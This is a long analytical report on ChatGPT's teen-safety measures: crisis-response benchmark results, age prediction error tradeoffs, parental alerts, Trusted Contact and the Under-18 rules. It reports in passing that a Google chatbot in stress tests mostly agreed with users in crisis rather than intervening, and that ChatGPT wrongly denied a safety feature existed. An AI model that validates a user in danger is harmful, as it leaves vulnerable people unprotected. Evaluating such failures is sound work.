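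Even when a model fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one recommended resource in 35.3 per cent of conversations. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), which appears to describe the same research, makes the stronger claim that chatbots frequently fail to refer users to resources. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations with a missing resource. In 94.5 per cent of them, the model had at some point encouraged the user to contact a crisis line, a professional or someone they trusted, and in the other 5.5 per cent it had suggested none of these. That 5.5 per cent equates to about 2 per cent of all conversations in which a model fully recognised the crisis.

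Models were also hardly more helpful when the danger was greater. They met about 70 per cent of the criteria when a user was planning to harm themselves and 72 per cent when the user was already acting. Scores were similar whether or not the user was under 18, but Rein and colleagues did not check whether the suggested help was suitable for a minor.

OpenAI's models did fairly well. GPT-5.6 Terra met 76.4 per cent of the criteria by weight, compared with 71.4 for the median model and 88.4 for the top scorer, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. Muse Spark also wrote by far the longest replies, which gave it more chances to meet a criterion. When Rein and colleagues adjusted for length, Terra came first and Sol third. The adjustment may overcorrect, since useful content such as a phone number or a safety plan also makes a reply longer.

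These results don't transfer directly to ChatGPT. Rein and colleagues tested each model with a standard instruction to be a helpful assistant and without ChatGPT's routing, classifiers or safety summaries. OpenAI has also since tuned a version of Sol for ChatGPT. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* that Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens directly and found failures in five key areas.

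DistressBench also provides little evidence about very long use. Models met 74.2 per cent of the criteria in single exchanges and 68.5 per cent in longer conversations, but nearly all of the longer ones had only three user messages. The longer conversations may also have been harder, so the difference doesn't prove that the models got worse as a conversation went on.

In a smaller part of the project, closer to the Raine case, testers trying to provoke failures held 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each. In 18, the chatbot broke at least one rule, most often by agreeing with the user instead of intervening. But the chatbot was a Google model, and the testers chose the subjects on which long efforts to build rapport worked best. The conversations were also far shorter than the seven months of conversations Adam's parents described.

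Rein and colleagues tried to measure how replies changed from one message to the next, but dropped the attempt because clinicians rating individual replies agreed barely more than they would by chance. As part of those ratings, clinicians said whether they would send each reply to the user. The replies they would send met 66.5 per cent of the criteria on average, compared with 58.2 per cent for the others, so higher scores were only weakly associated with clinicians' preferences.

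## Can ChatGPT tell who is under 18?

ChatGPT should refuse anyone who asks for a suicide method, but most of the protections OpenAI has added for teenagers since the lawsuit work only on accounts the company classes as under 18. OpenAI said at launch that ChatGPT for Teens switches on if a user gives an age from 13 to 17 or if the software estimates that they are a minor. A 15-year-old who registers as 19 and isn't identified as a minor by the software gets the adult version, which has looser limits on violent role play and depictions of self-harm. OpenAI says it shows no advertising in teenage accounts, but Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) points out that a teenager with the adult version may see it.

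### How age prediction works

When OpenAI announced age prediction in September 2025, it warned that even the most advanced systems would sometimes struggle to predict age. At the time, teenagers got extra safeguards only if they gave their real age at registration. By November, users the software had flagged were already receiving emails about the new protections, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). The official rollout began on 20 January 2026.

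The software estimates age from how long an account has existed, the times of day someone uses it, patterns of use over time and the age the user gave. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics of conversation. The stated age is only one signal, so the software can move an account into the teenage version even if its owner entered an adult's date of birth. The estimate can also change, so someone who has used the adult version for months may suddenly lose it.

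All of these signals are ambiguous. A maths teacher and a pupil may both ask about the same algebra problem and be inactive during lessons. A 17-year-old and an 18-year-old in the same class could produce almost identical signals. Adam Raine would probably have been easier to identify as a minor, since his parents say ChatGPT's memory contained his age.

In January OpenAI repeated, in vaguer terms, its promise to treat users as minors when their age is uncertain. Adults wrongly classified as minors can prove their age through Persona, an identity-verification company.

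Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government document or both. If it gets both, it reads the date of birth and checks that the face matches the photograph on the document. OpenAI says that it receives only a date of birth or an estimated age, never the selfie or the document, and that Persona deletes the images within seven days. In November 2025, PiunikaWeb had reported a promise of immediate deletion.

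Biometric Update, a trade publication, criticizes OpenAI for calling the check "fast" and "simple" without plainly telling people that it involves biometrics. Persona, which runs the check, also checks ages for Roblox and Reddit, so some people will already have been through the process.

Once Persona has verified someone, OpenAI stops predicting that person's age. Some adults can therefore avoid having their habits analysed, though OpenAI does not offer verification on every account. This policy also makes Persona's mistakes hard to correct. If an older brother takes the selfie for a flagged 16-year-old, OpenAI switches off the system that flagged the teenager.

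### Two errors that pull against each other

Age prediction can mistake a minor for an adult or an adult for a minor. The software estimates the probability that a user is under 18. As with the self-harm classifiers, a lower threshold catches more teenagers but also restricts more adults.

Suppose, for illustration, that ChatGPT has 900 million adult users and 100 million under 18. With a high threshold for flagging a user as a minor, the software misses 15 per cent of the minors and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the adults. That leaves 15 million minors in the adult version and puts 18 million adults in the teenage one. If OpenAI lowers the threshold so that the software misses only 5 per cent of the minors but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the adults, those numbers become 5 million and 90 million. The lower threshold protects 10 million more minors but restricts 72 million more adults, about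 seven for each additional minor protected.

The error rates in this example are invented, but the user numbers are roughly realistic. Common Sense Media puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than a billion, and the Wall Street Journal reported that about 100 million weekly users are under 18. OpenAI can reduce both error rates at once only by making the age estimate more accurate, with better signals or more time to collect them.

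The best-known real figure also comes from the Journal, which reported that OpenAI's system at one point classed about 12 per cent of minors as adults, according to The Decoder's summary. Twelve per cent of 100 million is 12 million people. OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. The Next Web's figure of about 10 per cent for internal tests may be a later result, or may measure something slightly different.

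The 12 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing which minors OpenAI counted. For example, if 70 out of every 100 minors give their real age, the software only has to find the 30 who lie. If it misses 12 of all 100, it misses 40 per cent of those who lie, which would be poor. But if the 12 per cent refers only to those who lie, it misses fewer than four in every 100 minors. With 100 million minors, that would be 3.6 million people instead of 12 million.

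There seems to be no public figure for how many adults the software mistakes for teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults were stuck in the teenage version and worried that the age check would invade their privacy. But complaints are a bad guide to which error is more common, because an adult who loses features has good reason to complain, while a 14-year-old given the adult version may be happy with it.

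Advertising revenue could also influence where OpenAI sets the threshold. The teenage version of ChatGPT shows no ads, so the company may lose revenue each time the software mistakes an adult for a teenager. Nothing public shows that this has affected OpenAI's choice, but the possibility is a reason to want figures on both how often adults are mistaken for teenagers and how often teenagers are mistaken for adults.

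A teenager can also lose existing protections. If OpenAI wrongly concludes that a user has turned 18, a linked parent may get a notice that the protections will soon end. But the parent can't correct the mistake, because only the teenager can complete the age check, according to another OpenAI help page. The protections may therefore continue only if the teenager chooses to keep them.

### Why OpenAI says it needs up to two weeks

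In October 2026, OpenAI defended the speed of its age-prediction system after the Youth AI Safety Institute reported that its adult-registered test accounts had stayed in the adult version even when testers wrote that they were 13. According to *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says* (Fried, 2026), the company said that it deliberately relies on several signals instead of accepting a stated age, and that a prediction can take up to two weeks. In the meantime, users get some added content protections, though weaker than those in ChatGPT for Teens.

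There is good reason to want several signals, because someone who types "I'm 13" may be a novelist trying out dialogue or a child briefly using a parent's account. Waiting for more evidence can reduce the risk of mistaking adults for minors and also of mistaking minors for adults, while changing the threshold can't reduce both. The institute also tested for only seven days, so it didn't establish what would have happened in the second week.

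But the wait is hard to reconcile with the promise to use the under-18 version whenever information is incomplete, because OpenAI has less information about a new account than about almost any other. As recently as June 2026, when Florida sued, the company said it was "defaulting users whose age we are not confident into our more protective experience", according to WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. In October, though, it said that a new user who claims to be an adult gets something between the adult and under-18 versions.

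To keep the promise literally, OpenAI would have to make every new adult user spend up to two weeks in the teenage version or send Persona a selfie, and many would probably go to a competitor. OpenAI may have good reasons for its compromise, but it should have told parents about it from the start.

OpenAI could also apply the teenage protections as soon as a user repeatedly writes that they are 13, and lift them later if the other signals point to an adult. The novelist would lose some role play for a few days. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, an article about the institute's tests, Fowler (2026) goes further, calling on OpenAI either to identify teenagers much faster or to require stronger age checks before it lets people in.

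The two-week wait would have made little difference to Adam, who had been using ChatGPT for months. It matters more for a teenager in danger who is new to ChatGPT, or who opens a second account to avoid the restrictions on the first. A new account has no history, so the software would probably have to start estimating the user's age again.

### Other ways to check age

OpenAI could rely more on other methods, but each has its own gaps.

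| Method | Whom it catches | Cost in privacy | How a teenager could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated age | Teenagers who tell the truth | Very low | Enter an earlier year of birth |
| Identity document | Almost anyone who can't produce an adult's document | High. Adults have to show a document and sometimes their face | Borrow an adult's document, and the adult as well if the check includes a selfie |
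| Face estimation | Teenagers who look clearly younger than 18 | Considerable. A company analyses the user's face, though it need not learn their name | Ask someone older to take the selfie, or simply look 18 |
| Age signal from a phone or app store | Teenagers whose parents entered the right age on the device | Low. The app receives an age range | Use a device that an adult set up as their own |

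Stated age is the weakest of these, but ChatGPT still relies on it heavily. Florida alleges that the free version has no age check and that the paid version only asks for an age (Route Fifty, *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit*, 2026). That allegation leaves out age prediction, which OpenAI had started introducing more than four months earlier. When Common Sense Media created free and paid accounts in August and September, ChatGPT asked for an age each time but never for proof.

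A compulsory document check, which would meet the Raines' demand for mandatory age verification, would stop far more teenagers at registration. It would also make hundreds of millions of adults prove their age, and those without a suitable document would be limited to the teenage version. Most adults avoid this under OpenAI's present system, which sends people to Persona mainly when its software classifies them as minors. A stricter prediction threshold would send more adults there, with some loss of privacy.

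Face estimation needs no document, but it is likely to be least useful for people close to 18. Few people could reliably tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old by looking, and software relies on the same visible features. A company could let people through only if they appear to be at least 21, which would stop more minors but also require more young adults to show a document such as a passport. OpenAI's help page gives no error rate for Persona's selfie check, so outsiders can't tell how many minors pass it.

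Age signals from phones and computers look more promising, and California will soon require them. Under the Digital Age Assurance Act, parents enter a child's age when they set up a device, and the device sends apps the user's age range, one of four. Users don't need photo identification, according to The Record's *California enacts age verification, chatbot laws*. The system resembles the device setting Ambrose proposed. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers Windows, macOS, Android and iOS, according to Tech Newsday's *California mandates OS-level age signals for app developers by 2027* (2026).

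OpenAI supported the law alongside Google, Meta and others. The companies argued that it balanced age checks and privacy better than laws in other states, according to Engadget's *California enacts age-gate law for app stores*. It also suits OpenAI to leave the age question to parents and device makers. But the law could make it harder for the company to claim it didn't know a user was under 18. Developers must request the age signal when a user downloads and launches an app, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Once they receive it, the law treats them as knowing the user's age range wherever that person uses the service, even if they ignore the signal.

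The main advantage for ChatGPT would be speed, because OpenAI could learn that a user is 14 when they first open the app, instead of waiting two weeks for a pattern to emerge. California went further in September 2026 with laws that extend age checks to AI chatbots (McConvey, 2026, *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots*).

The signal is only as accurate as the age parents enter, though. A teenager using a parent's old phone may be identified as an adult, and one who uses ChatGPT only in a browser on a shared computer may never send a useful signal. OpenAI would still need age prediction to find these teenagers, and it would have to decide what to do when the device indicates an adult but the conversations suggest a child.

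## Parental controls, alerts and Trusted Contact: who is told of danger?

Once OpenAI has identified a user as a teenager, it can make ChatGPT more careful, but the chatbot can't check on the teenager in person. Maria Raine objected in Sacramento that ChatGPT knew of her son's plan and nobody was notified. OpenAI now offers two kinds of alert. A safety notification goes to a parent who has linked an account to a teenager's, and Trusted Contact lets an adult choose someone to be alerted. Both require two people to agree beforehand. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many families or adults have set them up.

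### Linking a parent and a teenager

OpenAI launched the controls on 29 September 2025 with a post called *Introducing parental controls* (2025). It developed them with Common Sense Media, according to The Star's *What we know about ChatGPT’s new parental controls* (2025), a reprinted New York Times article. The launch post quoted Common Sense Media's Robbie Torney, who called the controls "a good starting point" but only part of the solution. A year later, the organisation was far more critical.

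Either the parent or the teenager can send the invitation to link accounts, and the other has to accept it, according to OpenAI's help page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. A parent can link to several teenagers, but each teenager can link to only one parent at a time. OpenAI therefore has no second parent to alert, even if the parents live apart or the linked parent is on a night flight.

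The linked parent can set quiet hours, during which the teenager can't use ChatGPT, and can switch off voice mode, image generation and memory. OpenAI has since added settings for study mode, health data and the tools that let ChatGPT browse the web or run code with an internet connection. The teenager can see these settings but can't change them while the accounts are linked.

Many parents will probably leave the defaults alone. The filter for graphic content, romantic role play and similar material is on by default, and quiet hours are off. Memory is on in most places. OpenAI may use a linked teenager's conversations to improve its models unless the parent opts out. Adam's parents allege that he was often on ChatGPT past two in the morning. Quiet hours could have blocked his account at that time, but only if someone had scheduled them.

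Parents can't read the conversations or see what a teenager is doing on ChatGPT. OpenAI's support staff won't provide a transcript either, even after an alert.

A teenager can unlink the accounts at any time. OpenAI then notifies the parent, who loses both the settings and the alerts. A teenager who wants to hide a crisis can therefore turn off the alerts first. A compulsory link wouldn't be much stronger, because teenagers can open another account with a different email address or use ChatGPT without logging in, as Consumer Reports pointed out. The parent isn't told about either workaround, but a notice of unlinking at least gives the parent a reason to ask why.

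### From a warning sign to a parent's phone

Software looks for signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, and a small team of trained people reviews any case it finds. If the reviewers see a serious concern, OpenAI alerts the linked parent by email, text message or push notification. These safety notifications are on by default, and the software can't send one about self-harm without a reviewer's approval.

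OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the reviewers' work most fully, though it mainly concerns violence. Reviewers look at the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any pattern in the person's behaviour over time. OpenAI limits their access to user information and binds them to confidentiality. They probably handle self-harm in the same way, in which case a reviewer could see that an alarming paragraph is part of a novel.

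The alert briefly describes the type of concern and may list sources of support, but it includes nothing from the conversation. This spares the teenager from having a parent read months of private writing. OpenAI advises the parent to ask about the teenager's immediate safety, listen without judgment and help them reach a trusted person, a professional or a helpline. But the parent can't tell from the alert how serious a self-harm concern is, and a frightened teenager may deny everything when asked.

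OpenAI widened the alerts twice in 2026. In July it began telling parents when it had banned a linked teenager's account over violent activity. OpenAI said these alerts were not meant for fiction, gaming, political discussion or general anger. In August it added alerts for signs of disordered eating, which reviewers also check before an alert goes out.

OpenAI's help page gives no target for how quickly an alert about a teenager should arrive. It may take a few hours after a family links its accounts before alerts can start, and OpenAI warns that the alerts are not real-time monitoring. If danger builds over months, as the Raines say it did for Adam, a delay of several hours would hardly matter in the early weeks but could matter a great deal on the last night.

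### How Trusted Contact works

Trusted Contact, which OpenAI introduced in May 2026, follows similar steps, except that an adult user chooses who is told of danger by naming one other adult in ChatGPT's settings. That person has a week to accept.

If OpenAI's software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to reach out to that person first and suggests how to begin. Trained reviewers then look at the case, and OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour. If they agree that the concern may be serious, the contact gets a short message by email, by text or in the app. The message explains in general terms that self-harm came up in a potentially worrying way, asks the contact to check in, and links to expert guidance on difficult conversations. It includes no transcript or details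 of the chat.

A one-hour human review, though quick, may be too slow for someone who has already begun to harm themselves, so ChatGPT is supposed to direct people to helplines or emergency services in the meantime.

The warning to the user is probably the best part of the design, because it gives them a chance to reach out to their contact themselves. But ChatGPT gives the warning before the review, so users hear about false alarms that reviewers later dismiss. Users can also remove their contact at any time, and OpenAI doesn't explain in its announcement whether that would stop an alert already under review.

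OpenAI's account of the parental alerts includes no such warning to the teenager. In BrightCanary's *How to Use ChatGPT Parental Controls*, a tester had to press ChatGPT repeatedly before it gave a roughly correct account of when parents are notified. The company argues that teenagers who are told their parents won't be notified, and then find out that they were, will be more likely to evade the controls. BrightCanary has an interest in the criticism because it sells a competing product that scans everything a child types, but its point about trust is still a good one. OpenAI could explain the rule when the accounts are linked and again before an alert, although some teenagers might then say less.

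### Why most alarms would be false

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.05 per cent of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Neither figure can be derived from the other because their definitions differ. OpenAI cautioned that both could change significantly as its methods improved.

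These tiny percentages amount to large numbers of people. OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* put ChatGPT's users at 1.2 billion in October 2026. If they were all active every week and the share had stayed the same, 1.8 million people a week would show explicit signs.

Because real danger is rare, most alerts can be false even when the classifier is accurate, which is also a problem for automatic stops. Take 1,000,000 users, of whom 1,500 show explicit signs of danger in a given week. Suppose a classifier catches 90 per cent of those 1,500 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 998,500. It would flag 1,350 people correctly and 9,985 by mistake, so about 12 per cent of its alerts would be correct. OpenAI made the same point with the example of a test for a rare disease, which can flag more healthy people than sick ones even if it is highly accurate.

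Human review can improve this greatly. Suppose reviewers approve an alert for 90 per cent of the true cases they see and dismiss 95 per cent of the false ones. All these rates are invented for illustration.

| Stage | Users showing explicit signs | Other users | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,500 | 998,500 | |
| Flagged by the classifier | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12 per cent |
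| Alert sent after review | 1,215 | 499 | 71 per cent |

After review, roughly seven in ten alerts would be correct. But the reviewers would miss 135 people in addition to the 150 the classifier missed, so no alert would be sent for 285 of the original 1,500. Strangers would also have read some of the most private messages of almost 10,000 people who showed no such signs.

Review also takes a lot of work. At ten minutes a case, reviewing the 11,335 users flagged in each million covered would take about 1,900 hours a week, or 47 people working full time. Covering all 1.2 billion users would take nearly 57,000 reviewers. OpenAI describes its team as small, so either relatively few people have signed up or the software sends reviewers far fewer cases than in this example. A much better classifier could reduce the number of cases, as could a stricter threshold that misses more people in danger.

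A better classifier would help more than faster reviewers. If it still caught 90 per cent of true cases but wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of other users, 57 per cent of its alarms would be correct before human review. OpenAI has not published either rate for its alerts, so outsiders cannot tell how close its system is to that performance.

The real task may be harder than the example suggests, because the alerts are meant for serious cases, which are presumably rarer than OpenAI's 0.15 per cent. That figure includes people who show signs of possible planning but may not be in acute distress. But it also covers users of all ages. If linked teenagers were three times as likely to show such signs, 29 per cent of the classifier's alarms would be true instead of 12 per cent.

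How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after one. An unnecessary helpline number briefly irritates a user, but an unnecessary alert can expose something a teenager had told nobody. When OpenAI launched parental controls, it acknowledged that it would sometimes raise an alarm when there was no real danger, but said that alerting a parent was better than staying silent. Most parents would probably agree, even if three in ten alerts were wrong, though their children might not.

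### When OpenAI contacts the police

Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) noted that OpenAI's policy in August 2025 was not to refer self-harm cases to the police. It cited a 29-year-old woman who had asked ChatGPT for help with a suicide note. ChatGPT did not encourage her, but it alerted nobody. Axios wrote that a human therapist would have been obliged to alert someone.

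OpenAI may have only an email address and some text, whereas a therapist knows who the patient is and can ask follow-up questions. When OpenAI disclosed that it might report threats against other people, Futurism asked how it would find a user's exact location. It also asked how OpenAI would stop someone from impersonating someone else and making threats to send armed police to their door. Both questions also apply to self-harm.

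False alarms are another reason for caution. If the example above were extended to 1.2 billion users, it would produce about 600,000 wrong alerts a week even after human review. OpenAI couldn't reasonably send the police to all of those people. A workable rule would have to be far narrower, perhaps limited to people who write that they have already acted.

Altman made an exception for minors on 16 September 2025, when he wrote that OpenAI would contact the authorities if harm was imminent and it couldn't reach the parents. Dexerto's headline, "ChatGPT will now contact police if it detects 'imminent harm' from user", left out the condition about the parents and the limit to minors. Two weeks later, OpenAI was less definite, writing that it was still working out how and when to contact the police or other emergency services, for example if it couldn't reach a parent. That sentence was still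 in OpenAI's post after an update in July 2026.

In its April 2026 statement, OpenAI distinguished more clearly between harm to others and harm to oneself. The company notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to other people, even if the user has not named a target, a method and a time. For self-harm, it listed crisis referrals, alerts to parents and the trusted contact feature, which was about to launch. In the most serious cases, ChatGPT tells the person to seek emergency help.

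OpenAI does not appear to have changed this rule by December 2026. When an adult is in danger of suicide, OpenAI gives them a crisis referral and alerts their trusted contact if they have set one up. When a teenager is in danger, it alerts a linked parent. Altman's promise to call the authorities if the parents can't be reached still stands, but OpenAI does not seem to have published a procedure for this. Teenagers without a linked parent are the least protected, because it isn't clear how OpenAI would find their parents.

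Police and other authorities can also ask OpenAI for user data. Under a policy in force since 1 January 2026, the company may provide it if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026). A parent who calls the police after an alert could therefore lead to such a request, but someone outside OpenAI has to act first.

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. It gave no breakdown, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), so the public can't tell how many involved minors or whether any involved self-harm. Under the April rule, nearly all should have been about threats to others. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, noted that there was no earlier figure for comparison. OpenAI plans to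 begin regular safety reports in early 2027.

In the same post, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end conversations in which a user fixates on violence. The Raines have asked for ChatGPT to automatically end conversations about suicide methods, but OpenAI has so far preferred to keep those users talking. Since OpenAI can evidently end a chat, it must treat the two subjects differently because it thinks a suicidal person is safer in the conversation than out of it.

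### How the controls did in tests

Reporters and researchers began testing the controls soon after launch. The Washington Post reporter whom the Raines cite got around them within minutes. Movieguide, a family film-review site, reported second-hand on tests in which ChatGPT sometimes made pictures after a parent had switched off image generation. Alerts about troubling conversations sometimes didn't arrive, or took up to 24 hours.

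Lyonne Zhu of the non-profit Family Online Safety Institute tested the controls with a simulated teenager's account. In *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls Parental Controls*, Zhu found that some safeguards worked as intended but others took effect late or let risky content through. Zhu also raised concerns about purchases inside the chat, which most of the debate about ChatGPT and teenagers has ignored.

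BrightCanary, the rival seller, ran the most persistent of the early tests of the alerts. For its *ChatGPT Safety Notifications*, a tester set up an account for an invented 13-year-old and spent several weeks sending messages that openly described suicidal intent. The tester concluded that the alerts had failed. This result would be weak evidence alone, because it came from one account and the company profits if parents distrust OpenAI's alerts. But in October 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute reported that its testers had received no alerts from more than a dozen newly linked accounts.

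Human review makes these tests harder to interpret than tests of ChatGPT's replies. A reviewer who sees a new account with a string of blunt statements and no schoolwork may correctly guess that nobody is in danger, in which case OpenAI had a good reason to withhold the alert. But a real teenager who opens an account during a crisis could look much the same, so dismissing such cases is a considerable risk.

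Trusted Contact has had less testing, and the main criticism is that people don't know it exists. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), reporter Rhitu Chatterjee asked a colleague who had never used ChatGPT to sign up. The app prompted her to choose a voice but never mentioned Trusted Contact. When she asked about it aloud, ChatGPT suggested she might be thinking of another app, and acknowledged the feature only after Chatterjee corrected it. Neither Chatterjee, an existing user, nor her editor had been notified about the feature.

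OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact didn't yet work in voice conversations, but that the company was working on it. In typed conversations, ChatGPT "may" suggest setting up a contact when it detects suicidal thoughts and significant distress. The user then has to find someone, send an invitation and wait for a reply in the middle of a crisis. OpenAI also reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers. The company could easily mention the feature when people open an account, as a doctor's receptionist asks for an emergency contact.

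### When it helps to tell someone

Suicide prevention experts broadly agree that contact with other people protects those at risk. The American Psychological Association advised OpenAI on Trusted Contact, and its head, Arthur Evans, supported choosing someone in advance because this makes reaching out easier while preserving users' "choice and autonomy". His reasoning supports a contact chosen by the user more than an alert to whichever parent has linked an account.

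Some people at risk want such a feature. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who runs the suicide prevention charity Now Matters Now, held focus groups with people in its peer support programme. They said they would like to set up a contact while thinking clearly, for use when suicidal thoughts became overwhelming. Whiteside tried the feature and found its steps simple, but thought they might be harder for someone very upset to follow. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, wanted OpenAI to offer Trusted Contact to all users before any emergency.

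The people in Whiteside's groups had already talked to others about their suicidal thoughts. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people who have never told anyone may be reluctant to sign up. Many who seriously consider suicide believe they are a burden and others would be better off without them, so asking a friend to be their emergency contact may feel like adding to it. Lockman also doubts that a chatbot can replace a clinician in working out whom a person should choose. She still sees the feature as one more chance to connect someone with human support.

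These experts were discussing a feature for adults. A teenager's linked parent will often be the right person to tell, because a parent can stay in the room, call a doctor and make the home safer. The Raines' case rests partly on the belief that they would have done such things if they had known. But an alert could make matters worse if the teenager is afraid of that parent, or if the conversation was about violence at home. It could also lead to the disclosure of other private matters, since a girl whose parents don't know she is gay might have to explain why she was so upset.

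Reviewers could take some of this into account, since they can see the conversation around the warning sign. OpenAI hasn't published a rule for what they should do if the linked parent appears to be the source of the danger. They have no other relative to notify, because according to the help page a teenager can have only one linked parent and can't use Trusted Contact.

A critic named Cherkin told Consumer Reports that parental controls put the burden on parents to find and adjust settings, when the company should have built a safer product. The Raines' lawyers make a similar argument. The objection is fair if alerts are used as a substitute for safer replies, but even if the chatbot answered perfectly, some teenagers in danger would tell no one else.

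## ChatGPT for Teens and the independent test of it

On 18 December 2025, OpenAI added the Under-18 Principles to the Model Spec. These were its first published separate rules for how ChatGPT talks to teenagers. Eight months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which applies them. Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT before and after the launch and found that it generally gave teenagers no dangerous information. But it often failed to direct them to professional help, and it still talked to them much like a friend.

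### What ChatGPT must not do with teenagers

According to OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), the company puts teenagers' safety first even when that conflicts with other goals, whereas it aims to give adults as much autonomy as it considers safe and feasible. It also commits to encouraging teenagers' offline relationships, setting clear expectations, and neither condescending to teenagers nor treating them as adults. The general rules, including the ban on enabling self-harm, still apply to teenagers.

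The rules for teenagers differ most clearly from the adult rules on role play. CDO Magazine reported that the model must avoid immersive romantic role play with teenagers, and first-person sexual or violent role play even if it isn't graphic. It also must not advise a teenager on how to hide unsafe behaviour from a parent. These limits apply even if the teenager calls the request fictional, hypothetical, historical or educational. Adults face fewer limits, since Altman wanted ChatGPT to help them write stories that depict a suicide.

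Altman said in September 2025 that ChatGPT would not discuss suicide or self-harm with teenagers at all. The principles are looser, and allow the model to discuss these subjects if it takes extra care and urges the teenager to contact emergency services or a crisis line when the danger is imminent. This is probably the better rule, since a chatbot that refused to discuss suicide could leave a frightened teenager with nobody to talk to.

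The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft. The association's head, Arthur Evans, said that young people might benefit from AI tools if they balance them with human contact, and that trusted adults should thoroughly supervise and discuss young people's use of the tools. OpenAI gives parents limited means of doing this because parents can't read the conversations.

OpenAI revised the principles on the day it launched ChatGPT for Teens, this time focusing on relationships. In OpenAI's summary, ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. The rules, as Common Sense Media quotes them, are less strict on one point. The model "should take extra care not to initiate" talk of friendship or of personal feelings for the teenager. That wording seems to allow a friendly answer if the teenager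 calls ChatGPT a friend first. By contrast, Altman had promised adults a chatbot that would act like a friend if they wanted one.

OpenAI presents all of this as an aim. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as partly a target and says the models don't yet follow it perfectly. So when ChatGPT breaks one of the rules, OpenAI has fallen short of its goal but hasn't necessarily misdescribed its product. Parents who had read only the launch announcement might not see much difference between the two.

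### What was new in August 2026

ChatGPT for Teens is a set of defaults, instructions to the model, classifiers and interface features that OpenAI switches on for accounts it knows or believes belong to someone aged 13 to 17. It is not a separate app or model. Many of its parts already existed, including parental controls, age prediction, break reminders and Study mode.

Apart from the revised rules, the main additions were alerts about eating disorders, reminders before a teenager uploads a sensitive image, an introduction for new teenage users, and more study tools. Not all of these features were ready on 18 August. According to Common Sense Media, the eating-disorder alerts began on 10 September, and some features took more than four weeks to arrive. OpenAI didn't tell parents when each one went live.

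In an Associated Press story republished by ABC News, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, said the teenage version should be safe even for families that don't use parental controls. If OpenAI achieved this, it would answer the Raines' objection that settings protect only teenagers whose parents have found them. Allison Mishkin, who heads OpenAI's work on child development, said the company had identified cues in the model's language that might lead a teenager to form a relationship with it. According to a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, more than 70 per cent of American teenagers had turned to AI chatbots for companionship, and half did so regularly.

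The study features work best for students who want to use them. In Study mode, ChatGPT gives hints and asks questions before it gives answers, and parents can use the new Study Hours to make this mode the default at set times. But a student can often choose "Show me the answer", or return to ordinary ChatGPT by deleting a tag from a message. Ordinary ChatGPT then completed every assignment the testers gave it. Fried reported that OpenAI deliberately let students leave Study mode, after consulting education experts and teenagers. OpenAI and the testers agree on how Study Hours works but disagree about whether students should be able to override a parent's setting.

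### First reactions from child-safety experts

Common Sense Media's first response was fairly welcoming. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky approved of giving minors their own version and of publishing tests for users under 18, but questioned whether it would work. They wanted to know how many families had linked accounts, how quickly alerts reached parents, how often they failed, and how well OpenAI could find teenagers who gave a false age or weren't logged in. They also doubted that parental controls would reach most families, since many parents had found such settings on social media confusing or had never used them.

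They also noticed that teenagers can set ChatGPT to be warmer, friendlier and more enthusiastic, even though the new rules bar it from implying that it has feelings. A warm tone can affect a teenager emotionally even if ChatGPT never implies this. Common Sense Media's later test didn't cover the tone settings, so this concern remains untested.

Three days after the launch, *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that other experts wanted OpenAI to prove it could be trusted before such products were accepted.

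The technology columnist Mike Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, called the launch an admission that OpenAI can switch off harmful features at will and chooses to leave them on for adults. His argument is reasonable for simulated feelings, which Matthew Raine also criticises without limiting the complaint to teenagers. It is weaker for content, because limits on violent role play that suit a 14-year-old would hinder an adult crime writer. The later test also suggests that OpenAI can't switch off ChatGPT's friendly manner as easily as Elgan assumes.

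### How Common Sense Media tested it

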